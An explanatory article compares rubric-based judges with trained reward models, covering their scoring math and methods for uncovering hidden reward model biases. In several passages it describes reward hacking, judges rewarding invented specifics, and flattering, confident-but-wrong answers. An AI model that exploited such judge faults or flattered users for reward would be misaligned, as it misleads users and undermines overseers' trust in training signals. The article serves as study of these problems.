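# Rubrics and Trained Reward Models as Judges of Language Model Outputs

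## The two kinds of judge and how each produces a score

A judge is an automated system that rates a language model's response to a prompt, usually with a number. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on records of which responses people preferred, and it produces a score without giving reasons. A rubric judge uses a written list of criteria. A general-purpose language model checks the response against each criterion, and a fixed rule combines the results into a score. Developers use both kinds of judge to compare finished models and to train new ones. Advocates of rubrics argue that people can read written criteria, correct them and check them against human judgment, but cannot do this with the millions of weights inside a reward model. One reply is that written criteria leave out much of what people want from a response.

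### Why open-ended answers need a judge

Some outputs need neither kind of judge. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run generated code against a set of tests, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most chatbot requests, however, have no single correct answer to check against. A letter of complaint can succeed in many different wordings, and a summary of the evidence on a drug can be accurate but omit what the patient needed to know. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a response by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference answer. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this method needs a reference for every prompt and penalizes good answers that differ from it, and that its scores tend to track human preferences poorly.

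Human raters can grade such answers, but slowly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each prompt in a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts. One full pass through that set produces about 320,000 responses, which is too many for a panel of doctors to grade, so an automated judge grades them instead.

Judges are used both to measure how good a model is and to train it. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses a judge for measurement, with rubrics that physicians wrote. *LiveMedBench* (2026) does too, and its grader checks a response for wanted content, such as identifying norovirus as the likely cause, and for errors, such as suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. In training, the policy (the model being trained) produces several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm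 adjusts the policy's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge that slightly overrates long answers will misstate a result when used for measurement, but in training the policy can exploit that fault over thousands of updates, a problem known as reward hacking.

### From preference pairs to one number

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one a rater preferred. Raters sometimes rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, they ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters can also record how strongly they prefer one response, but reward models are usually trained only on which response they preferred.

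To get from such labels to a score, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that the chance of A beating B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through, gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

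Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.1 and response B a score of 1.3. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.50.

Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so scores of 12.1 and 11.3 would also give 0.69. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, training never directly compares responses to different prompts. A reward model's score ranks a response relative to others, on a scale with no natural zero or maximum.

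The network itself is usually a language model with one small addition, a linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single value. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A, as the model predicted, and 1.17 if the rater chose B. The unexpected label therefore changes the weights more. Training on many pairs widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, and the network learns to give higher scores to text with whatever features are common among the chosen responses.

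This procedure doesn't record why a rater preferred one response to the other. One rater may have preferred A because it was accurate, and another because it was warmer or had tidier formatting, but the label is the same. This is the root of the complaint that reward models are opaque, but it is also their main attraction. Lambert traces the whole technique to problems that people find hard to specify, and to the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". A rater who can't explain why one condolence letter is better than another can still pick the better one, and the training requires only that choice.

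### From criteria to one number

A rubric judge has three parts: the rubric, with a weight for each criterion; the judge model, which reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion; and the rule that combines the verdicts. Positive weights go to things a good response does, negative weights to faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule:

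score = (weights of wanted criteria met + absolute weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

For example, a user might ask how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. The rubric and two responses below are invented for this prompt.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water | 5 | met | met |
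| Warns against tumble-drying before the stain is gone | 3 | unmet | met |
| Gives the steps in numbered order | 2 | met | unmet |
| Recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas | −4 | commits the fault | avoids the fault |
| Score | | 7/14 = 0.50 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The ranking is right, as the rows show. Response A earns 5 and 2 points, but not the 4 it would have earned by leaving out the bleach. Response B earns 5, 3 and 4.

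But look at the 0.50. Response A tells someone to make a poisonous gas in the laundry room and keeps half marks. The author of the rubric may not want that, and other combining rules treat it differently. In the rule that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as standard, faults subtract from the total, the divisor contains only the positive weights, and the result stays between 0 and 1. *LiveMedBench* uses the same arrangement. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, has a harsher one, in which a confirmed fault cancels the credit that a response earned elsewhere. Applied to the wine stain, with a blank response added for comparison, the three rules give:

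| Combining rule | Response A | Response B | Blank response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for avoided faults (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Faults subtracted (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Faults cancel all credit (*V-Rubrics*) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Each rule has an odd result. Crediting avoided faults gives an empty response a score of 0.29. Subtracting faults and then cutting off at zero gives an empty response the same score as one that contains only the bleach advice. The veto gives Response A no credit for its sound advice about cold water. Under all three rules, a response that misses a critical wanted criterion can also make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. The choice of how to combine criteria into a score is separate from the list of criteria that people have in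 mind when they praise rubrics for being readable. Two laboratories can therefore use the same criteria and weights but reward different answers.

Some systems replace yes-or-no verdicts with the judge model's probability that a criterion holds, though *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that confident judges push these probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the scores change little. Gunjal and colleagues go further with a method they call implicit aggregation. They give the judge model the whole rubric at once, with the importance of each criterion described in words, and it returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge model combines the criteria itself and leaves no record of a separate verdict on each. In their experiments, models trained with this method did best overall, ahead of those trained with the explicit weighted sum, which they found easier to interpret but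 sometimes brittle.

Criteria also differ in how much judgment they require. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artifacts, which is easy to check. Another asks for engaging language that stimulates curiosity. Two careful people could disagree about whether a response meets that criterion, and the judge model's answer depends on whatever standard for engaging prose the model already has.

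### Written criteria and training are separate matters

Arguments about judges often conflate whether the criteria are written down with whether the judge was trained on preferences. A reward model and a plain rubric judge differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either one. Other judges differ from each of these two in only one respect.

A holistic judge is a language model that gives an overall verdict without a rubric. The best-known prompt for one, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, asks the model to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and then declare a winner or a tie. The prompt doesn't define these qualities, and the judge doesn't score them separately. A generative reward model is trained to write out reasons or criteria before its verdict. (Lambert uses the term more loosely, for language-model judges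 in general.) RM-R1, for instance, writes what its developers call a chain of rubrics. A trained rubric judge, such as R3, has learned to apply criteria that someone else supplies.

| | No written criteria | Criteria that the judge writes as it goes | Criteria fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge not trained on preferences | Holistic judge | Holistic judge with instructions to explain first | Rubric judge |
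| Judge trained on preferences | Reward model | Generative reward model | Trained rubric judge |

The middle column matters because when a judge writes its criteria during judging, people can inspect them only afterwards, too late to correct them before the score comes out. The judge may also write different criteria for the next response.

In the upper row, "not trained on preferences" means only that the model wasn't trained on preference pairs for judging. Most chat models have already been trained on human preferences to make them better assistants, so they have learned those preferences, along with any biases in them.

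In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best rubric method improved HealthBench scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, over training with a judge that gives only a 1-to-10 rating. This compares a rubric judge with a holistic one, both in the top row of the grid, so it supports writing criteria down but isn't evidence for or against trained reward models. The gain is smaller when the baseline judge can see a reference answer. In one set of runs on HealthBench prompts, the policy trained with the bare rating scored 23.9%, the one trained with a judge that could see a reference answer scored 31.7%, and the one trained with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers scored 35.9%. A good part of the advantage therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a right answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. HealthBench itself scores by rubric, which could favor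 a policy trained on rubrics, though Gunjal and colleagues also found smaller gains, up to 7%, on a multiple-choice science test.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also falls between the two kinds of judge, because it derives the criteria from human preference pairs without changing the judge model's weights.

### How the two kinds of judge developed

*The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of how rubrics are used with language models, traces them to educational assessment. There, a rubric is a scoring guide that lists the aspects of an answer to assess and describes stronger and weaker work on each. Rubrics were meant to help different markers score consistently and to give students feedback they could use.

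Reward models come from reinforcement learning, where researchers first used human preferences to train systems on control tasks whose goals were hard to write as a formula. Between 2019 and 2022 they applied the method to language models, for summarising and then for following instructions in general. The success of ChatGPT made reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on a reward model, the standard last stage of training a chatbot.

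Written rules entered that process early, but at first they only helped produce training data for reward models. For Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue system, people labeled conversations for breaches of specific rules, and the developers trained a second reward model on the labels. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced the same year, replaced many of the human labels with a language model's choices. The model receives a prompt, two responses and a set of written principles, and picks the response that fits the principles better. These picks become preference pairs for training a reward model. Anyone can read the constitution, but the judge that scores the policy is an ordinary reward model, which holds the principles in its weights rather than as readable text.

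Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI objected to this step in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They argued that principles such as choosing the less harmful response leave the model too much discretion, and that details may get lost when developers distil rules into a reward model. Their alternative breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology or judgmental language about the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. A weighted sum of those probabilities, with the weights fitted to ranked examples, is added directly to the score from a conventional reward model for helpfulness, so this early rubric reward was a hybrid. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels, but it only slightly beat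 the 95.8 of a baseline trained for helpfulness alone. The choice of grader mattered a great deal, since the smallest they tried judged 44% of propositions correctly and the largest 94%.

Those rules covered a few types of request. The next step, in 2025, was to write a separate rubric for each prompt. HealthBench did this for measurement, using rubrics written by physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* did it for training and had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well, because they missed what the particular question required. The method has since spread quickly. The May 2026 edition of the survey, by Liu, Jin and colleagues, covers dozens of systems and benchmarks that use rubrics, most of them from 2025 and 2026, in areas from medicine and law to video understanding. Writing a rubric for every training prompt costs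 money, so, according to Lambert, developers often start with a general rubric for the domain and have a supervising model work out the fine-grained scores for each prompt.

### The case for rubrics

Advocates of the rubric judge claim that it is readable, repairable, and safer to change than a reward model, and that its scores agree with people's judgments.

The most familiar claim for rubrics is that they are easier to read than reward models. *The Rules of the Game* compares a reward model to a "black-box scorer", and *Rubrics as Rewards*, from Scale AI, objects to "opaque reward functions" that pick up spurious correlations. In the wine stain example, a reader can trace the rubric's 0.86 to four verdicts but can't break the reward model's 2.1 into recognisable parts. The claim is strongest for the criteria and weights, and weaker for the verdicts, because the judge model that issues them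 is itself a large neural network. Mahmoud and colleagues agree that rubrics are easier to interpret and control, but add that a rubric score remains a proxy for quality.

People can repair a rubric because they can read it. If Response A's half marks are wrong, someone can raise the weight on the fault or turn it into a veto, then rescore the old responses within minutes. Xie and colleagues call such criteria "inherently interpretable and editable". A reward model that makes the same mistake has no line to edit. In Mu and colleagues' own work, some annotators favoured responses to people in distress that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to anyone living elsewhere. They write that fixing such faults often requires new or relabelled data. With a rubric, someone can fix them by adding a criterion.

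The argument for rubrics is that they are safer to change than reward models, as well as more convenient. Wolfe points out that developers often revise safety specifications, and that with a reward model each revision means adjusting or re-collecting the preference data. Retraining on the new data then changes all the weights at once, which may remove the bias that prompted the work but introduce another that nobody has looked for. Editing a rubric should have a more limited effect if the judge model checks each criterion separately, because changing one criterion then leaves its verdicts on the others as they were. If the judge model instead reads the whole rubric and returns one rating, a new line could shift how it weighs all the others, and the argument is much weaker.

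The case for rubric judges rests heavily on their agreement with people. Gunjal and colleagues tested judge models of several sizes on pairs of answers built from roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts. A rubric raised the share of pairs ordered correctly at every size, and most for the small models. However, a practitioner had approved one answer in each pair, and the other was an altered version of it. It is easier to write criteria for spotting a planted flaw than for choosing between two honest attempts. Xie and colleagues compare a rubric judge with a reward model built on the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. On RewardBench2, which tests whether a judge can pick the better response, the rubric judge scored 80.91% with criteria drawn from 70 preference pairs, and the reward model scored 78.20% after training on 26 million. Lambert, drawing on wider evidence, writes that even language models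 trained specially for judging tend to score lower than conventional reward models on tests designed for reward models.

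## What a trained reward model hides and how it can be inspected

A reward model's accuracy on a test such as RewardBench2 shows how often it picks the better response, but not which features of the response raised the score. Although anyone can download an open reward model, read its weights, and compute its score for any text, nobody can describe in words what it rewards well enough to predict its scores on responses they haven't tried. Here, opacity means the lack of such a description. It comes in degrees, since a description can be partly right, so researchers can measure how much a method of inspection reduces it.

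Commercial reward models are usually secret, which is a further obstacle for outsiders, but the laboratory that owns the model does not have the description either.

### Why training leaves no description behind

Preference labels don't record the raters' reasons, so a reward model can learn anything that predicts the labels. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, points out that this includes the raters' mistakes and their bias toward certain styles.

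The labels are certainly noisy. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant and a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even after training on these pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected in 26% of them. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same responses. Where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after this training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human 86% of the time. Where the reward model had disagreed both times, the figure was 34%. Two models with separate training therefore rejected many of the same labels, which suggests that a good part of the 26% is careless or ambiguous labeling. (They could also share a misunderstanding of what the raters meant.)

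The model's scores contradict a quarter of its labels, which complicates the claim that a reward model absorbs whatever its labels contain. It does still pick up unintended features. Revel and colleagues checked each response for 19 features, of which only helpfulness and harmlessness were intended, and used a regression to estimate how many points each one added to the reward with the others held constant. Eloquence added 0.81 points, which is a fault if it lets a well-written wrong answer win. But it had added 1.40 before the model was trained on the Anthropic labels, and the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so in this case the human labels weakened an unwanted preference and strengthened a wanted one.

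Some of what a reward model rewards doesn't come from the labels. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each vocabulary held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

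Two reward models from the same developer ranked words quite differently. The one built on Gemma 2, a Google language model, gave its top scores to variants of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" almost last. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mainly in the rejected responses of safety datasets, so that training lowers the score of the word itself. A leaderboard wouldn't reveal this effect, which no rater would have intended.

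The difference between "love" and "freedom" could have come from the preference data or from the language models underneath. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships, such as "family", higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, this gap shrank only during about the first third of training. Training on around 100,000 pairs or more mostly closed it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

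These tests used one-word answers, and it isn't clear how much such preferences affect the score of a full page of text. But they show that a developer who had read every preference pair still wouldn't know everything the reward model favors.

A reward model gives no reasons for its scores, and a single score doesn't reveal them. Researchers can learn much more from thousands of scores by changing one thing about a response, scoring it again, and checking whether the score changes. Most inspection methods are more elaborate versions of this experiment.

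### Searching for biases with paired rewrites

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use the experiment to define what a bias is. Let A be any feature of a response that someone can describe, such as a numbered list or a closing pleasantry. For each prompt, a language model produces two versions of a response that differ as little as possible, except that one has A and the other doesn't. Averaging over many such pairs gives two quantities:

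R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a trusted judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

A feature A is a bias of the reward model if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that it raises the reward but makes the response worse according to the judge.

The trusted judge in their experiments was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because asking people about every pair would have cost too much. So each bias they report is, strictly, a disagreement between the reward model and Claude. If both overvalue some feature, J(A) is above 0.5 and the feature doesn't count as a bias under their definition, however much people dislike it. Wang and colleagues screened the final candidates themselves to reduce the opposite risk of calling something a bias when people wouldn't mind it. They also published sample pairs for readers to check.

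Measuring R(A) is easy once someone has thought of A, but earlier studies mostly tested attributes that people already suspected, such as length and flattery. Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary search to propose attributes automatically, running it separately on 20 topics. Several open language models answered prompts on a topic, the reward model scored the answers, and another language model looked for features that separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Its instructions didn't mention reward model bias, so that it wouldn't just repeat the well-known cases. In each round, the search measured R and J for every candidate and kept those with the best combinations of high R and low J. A language model then wrote four variations on each of these for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers tested the remaining candidates on fresh prompts with three different rewriting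 models, so that the quirks of one rewriter couldn't produce a finding.

The search produced 17 candidates across seven of the 20 topics when applied to Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench2 at the time. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest candidate came from the topic of political opinions. Its ancestry was as follows:

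| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | Pairs in which Claude preferred the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra space between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which led the search to related features. The first two lowered the reward, so they weren't biases, but they led to triple spacing, which was a bias that probably no one would have thought to check for. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spacing on other topics, it raised the reward in most of those that call for plain conversational text.

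More worryingly, on questions about events that never happened, the reward rose when a response quoted a named official or organization without giving a source. One user asked whether an update to the video game Elden Ring had secretly let console and PC players join each other. The original answer said that it couldn't verify this, and the rewrite added a made-up denial from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues then wrote a more general version of the feature by hand, covering any specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts about a 93% chance that a rater would prefer the version with the false details, whereas Claude preferred it in 16% of pairs.

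To see what the search would miss, the researchers planted artificial preferences in a reward model and checked whether the first stage would propose them. It often did, even when they obscured the signal with random noise, but much less often when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. The search could therefore miss a bias toward a feature that appears only in unusual responses. The results also depend on the prompts. Across a broad mixture of 512 prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that Skywork-V2-8B favored, but on requests for how-to guides it strongly favored lists too. The main results concern a single reward model. Wang and colleagues add that a language model trained against that model may never learn some of these biases, since hardly any model writes with triple spaces to begin with.

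### Recovering a rubric from a reward model

Sodhi and colleagues try to describe everything a reward model rewards, good and bad, rather than only its biases. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for the rubric that best reproduces the model's choices.

For each pair of responses, the reward model's two scores give a probability that the first response is better. A judge model with a rubric in its prompt gives such a probability too. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimizes the average distance between them:

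minimize over rubrics: average of KL(p, q)

where p is the reward model's probability, q is the rubric judge's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With only two outcomes,

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the earlier pair with scores of 2.1 and 1.3, p is 0.69. A rubric that leads the judge to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.017, while one that leads it to 0.20 gives 0.56. Because the divergence compares probabilities, an uncertain judgment adds little to it when the reward model is also uncertain about the pair.

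Rubrics are text, so ARGO can't adjust them by small numerical steps. It trains a language model to write them, using reinforcement learning in a loop of four steps:

1. The rubric-writing model produces a batch of candidate rubrics, with whatever criteria and scoring scheme it likes.
2. The judge model applies each candidate to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
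3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writing model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

The judge model's weights stay fixed throughout, as do the reward model's.

Sodhi and colleagues ran this on two reward models that had learned from different groups of raters. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users. Population B consists of experts who know OpenAI's policies better. The best rubrics differed as follows:

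| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| First category | Answers the request directly | Delivers exactly what the user asked for, at a proportionate length |
| Also rewards | Usable code, lists and plans; a confident tone; accepting the user's premise | Factual accuracy; short refusals; one targeted question when something essential is unclear |
| Marks down | Caution; refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Invented specifics; menus of options; false claims to have done something, such as sending an email |

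Both rubrics include accuracy, but Population A's lists it fourth, behind relevance, concrete deliverables and proactive help. The entry on deliverables calls them "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". A policy trained against that reward model could learn to confidently give users exactly what they request, with errors they notice only later. Sodhi and colleagues compare the Population A pattern with the flattery OpenAI had earlier documented in GPT-4o.

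Critics who call reward models black boxes say this kind of knowledge is missing, and developers can act on it before training anything. However, the ordinary users and the experts rated different prompts and responses, so part of the contrast between the two groups may come from the material.

The rubrics also changed form during the search. For Population B, the early ones had many caps and overrides, such as a limit on the overall score of any response with an invented citation. The middle ones used categories with percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The late ones, which matched the reward model best, dropped most of the explicit rules and weights and left the judge model to combine the criteria itself. Sodhi and colleagues see this as a helpful simplification because the early rules were brittle. But the rubric became a better match by including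 fewer explicit details, so someone who reads the final version learns which qualities count but not how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

In a separate experiment, ARGO recovered a rubric from a reward model for web pages. Human raters had compared pages for their looks, and the rubric put content quality, layout and typography above usability and reliable functioning. In the post's example, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though some of the page's buttons were broken. Because the reward model learned from judgments about appearance, it would be a mistake to use its score as a measure of a page's overall quality. It is puzzling that content quality was among the criteria with the most weight, since the pages in each pair had the same content and the criterion should rarely help a judge choose between them. A recovered rubric may contain criteria that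 have little effect on the reward model's choices.

How well do the rubrics match the reward models? The post gives two accuracy figures for Population A, both approximate. Rubrics that ARGO fitted to the reward model's labels reached 76% on held-out pairs, and rubrics that it fitted directly to the raters' own labels reached 64%. The main text defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model. The appendix, where these two figures appear, leaves unclear which held-out labels they refer to, and the meaning of the comparison depends on it:

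- If both figures are agreement with the reward model, the first set of rubrics had trained on the very target of the test, and its lead is no surprise.
- If both are agreement with human raters, the result is striking, because the reward model's labels would be a better guide to people's choices than those people's own labels.
- If each set faced its own kind of label, the gap may only mean that human labels are harder to predict.

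Sodhi and colleagues think the gap probably arises because the reward model smooths over noise in human preferences. That would fit *SEAL*'s finding that a reward model overrides many doubtful labels, but it doesn't show which of the three comparisons Sodhi and colleagues made.

### Looking inside the network

All the methods so far, including the token search, only feed the reward model text and read its scores. Other researchers study the model's internal computation, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

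As a language model processes a text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Because only a few features are active at a time, each tends to stand for something more specific than a single activation does, and people can try to name it by looking at the text that activates it most.

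There are two ways to use a sparse autoencoder on a reward model. *SAFER* (2025) passes chosen and rejected responses from a safety dataset through a finished reward model and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that every score traces back to a small number of features. The second approach is more ambitious because it changes how the model computes the score instead of only analyzing it afterwards. It still trains on ordinary preference pairs, without separate ratings for each quality.

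The weak point in both is naming the features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines two features. One responds to mathematical symbols and is easy to label. The other responds to words such as "think", "formula" and "must", so it could represent careful procedure, but it also responds to common function words. That interpretation is described in the paper as suggestive, and the paper makes no claim that either feature causes anything. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders when they began looking for biases. Rewriting worked better, though they think sparse autoencoders deserve more study.

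### How much a recovered rubric explains

One objection to the case for rubrics is that developers could keep the advantages of training a reward model on millions of preferences and recover readable criteria from it whenever they want them. The objection has some support, since ARGO revealed a reward model's preference for confident errors and an automated search found preferences that no one had suspected. Whether it succeeds depends on how much of the reward model's behavior the recovered criteria account for.

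If the 76% is agreement with the reward model, the rubric judge and the reward model pick different winners in about one pair in four. Random choice would give 50% agreement, so the rubric judge is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some of this agreement isn't due to the rubric. A capable judge model without one would also agree with the reward model on many pairs, because both tend to prefer good answers to bad ones.

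Agreement is also a lenient test, because a description can predict a reward model's scores without naming what causes them. If accurate responses also tend to be neatly formatted, a rubric that mentions only formatting will predict the scores of a reward model that responds only to accuracy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, ran a stricter test. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another by naming a behavior, such as breaking a task into ordered steps. Then they had another model add the behavior to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is correct, adding the behavior should raise the reward and removing it should lower the reward.

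Across three reward models, both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 38–48% of the explanations. The same explanations correctly predicted which response the reward model had preferred in 82–92% of cases. ARGO's 76% was on a harder task, because its rubric has to work for unseen pairs, whereas the explainer here was given the higher-scoring response before it wrote the explanation. Most explanations therefore identified the preferred response, but more than half failed the test of whether the behavior they named affected the score. Some failures probably come from the rewriting, because adding a behavior to a weak answer can damage the answer in other ways.

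The methods are improving. He and colleagues ran the same test on contrastive explanations, a 2024 technique from Jiang and colleagues that varies a response along a fixed list of attributes and records which changes alter the reward model's preference. Those explanations passed both edits only 19–23% of the time, so the success rate has roughly doubled since then. GPT-4o's explanations, produced without special training, passed 35–38% of the time. At this pace "temporary" could turn out to be right, but it isn't accurate yet.

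Some of what a recovered rubric leaves out must be harmless, such as disagreements over pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. Some will be preferences that hold only for certain requests, such as the preference for lists in how-to guides. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, and Sodhi and colleagues say that this can be too coarse when the domain is varied. The rest may include oddities that a model writing a sensible rubric would be unlikely to include, such as the effect of triple spacing and the low scores for words that name minorities. These oddities matter most to someone looking for hidden faults, but a search for the best overall agreement is unlikely to find them because each affects few ordinary pairs.

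A rubric can reproduce a reward model's choices without revealing a bias that the judge model shares. Suppose both models overrate long answers. The judge will pick the long answer without being told to, so a criterion about length would barely improve the match, and ARGO will probably not write one. Agreement will be high even though the rubric doesn't mention length. Wang and colleagues' definition would also miss this bias, because it counts a feature only when the judge disfavors it. Human verdicts on a sample of the pairs would help detect it.

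Editing a recovered rubric also does not change the reward model, so the rubric lacks the advantage that makes people want one. If developers deleted the line about minor inaccuracies from Population A's rubric, the reward model's weights and scores would stay the same. To change the scores, they have to retrain the reward model, as He and colleagues did with examples aimed at the biases they found, or intervene in its activations, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) tries for some of the simpler biases. They can also stop using the reward model and train against the edited rubric. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably such an edit would remove an unwanted preference and produce a better policy, and they propose experiments to test this and check for new faults.

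## What a rubric makes visible and what it leaves hidden

A rubric gives developers a standard they can read, but a judge model still has to apply it. So when people call a rubric judge interpretable, they may mean any of three things.

The standard is readable when a person can see which criteria and weights produce the score. The verdicts are readable when the person can also see which criteria the judge model marked as met in a particular response. The reasons are faithful when the features named in the criteria caused those verdicts. In the wine stain example, anyone can see that the rubric gives 3 points for a warning about tumble-drying and that Response B received them. But the score sheet doesn't show whether the judge model marked that criterion as met because the warning was there, or because the rest of the response was sensible and the model tended to approve everything in it.

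A written rubric always lets people read the standard, but whether they can also see the verdict on each criterion depends on the set-up. A judge model that checks criteria one at a time leaves a record of each verdict. Under implicit aggregation, the model gives a single rating for the whole rubric, so there is no such record. Even if the judge model is asked to explain each verdict, a rubric doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives the real reasons for the verdict, because the explanation is another output of the same network.

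### Scores that move together

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how a rater's general impression of a person influences the ratings of that person's separate qualities. Psychologists now call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a direct test for it in language models. The model rates one attribute of an asset, then rates the same attribute again after reading praise or criticism of an unrelated one, and a change in the rating indicates a halo effect.

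Most evidence about judges is less direct, because it comes from scores that a judge has already given. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o had scored responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. A factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind correlated scores, found one variable that correctness, completeness and style all followed closely, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correctness and style scores therefore largely repeated the same judgment, though they weren't interchangeable, because correctness also followed a second variable to some degree.

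Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, since a response that gets the facts right often covers more of them too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, addressed this with a method from educational testing. Twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli correlated the errors in those predictions across competencies. Even with general quality accounted for, the errors correlate if a judge that overrates an essay on one competency also tends to overrate it on the other four. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

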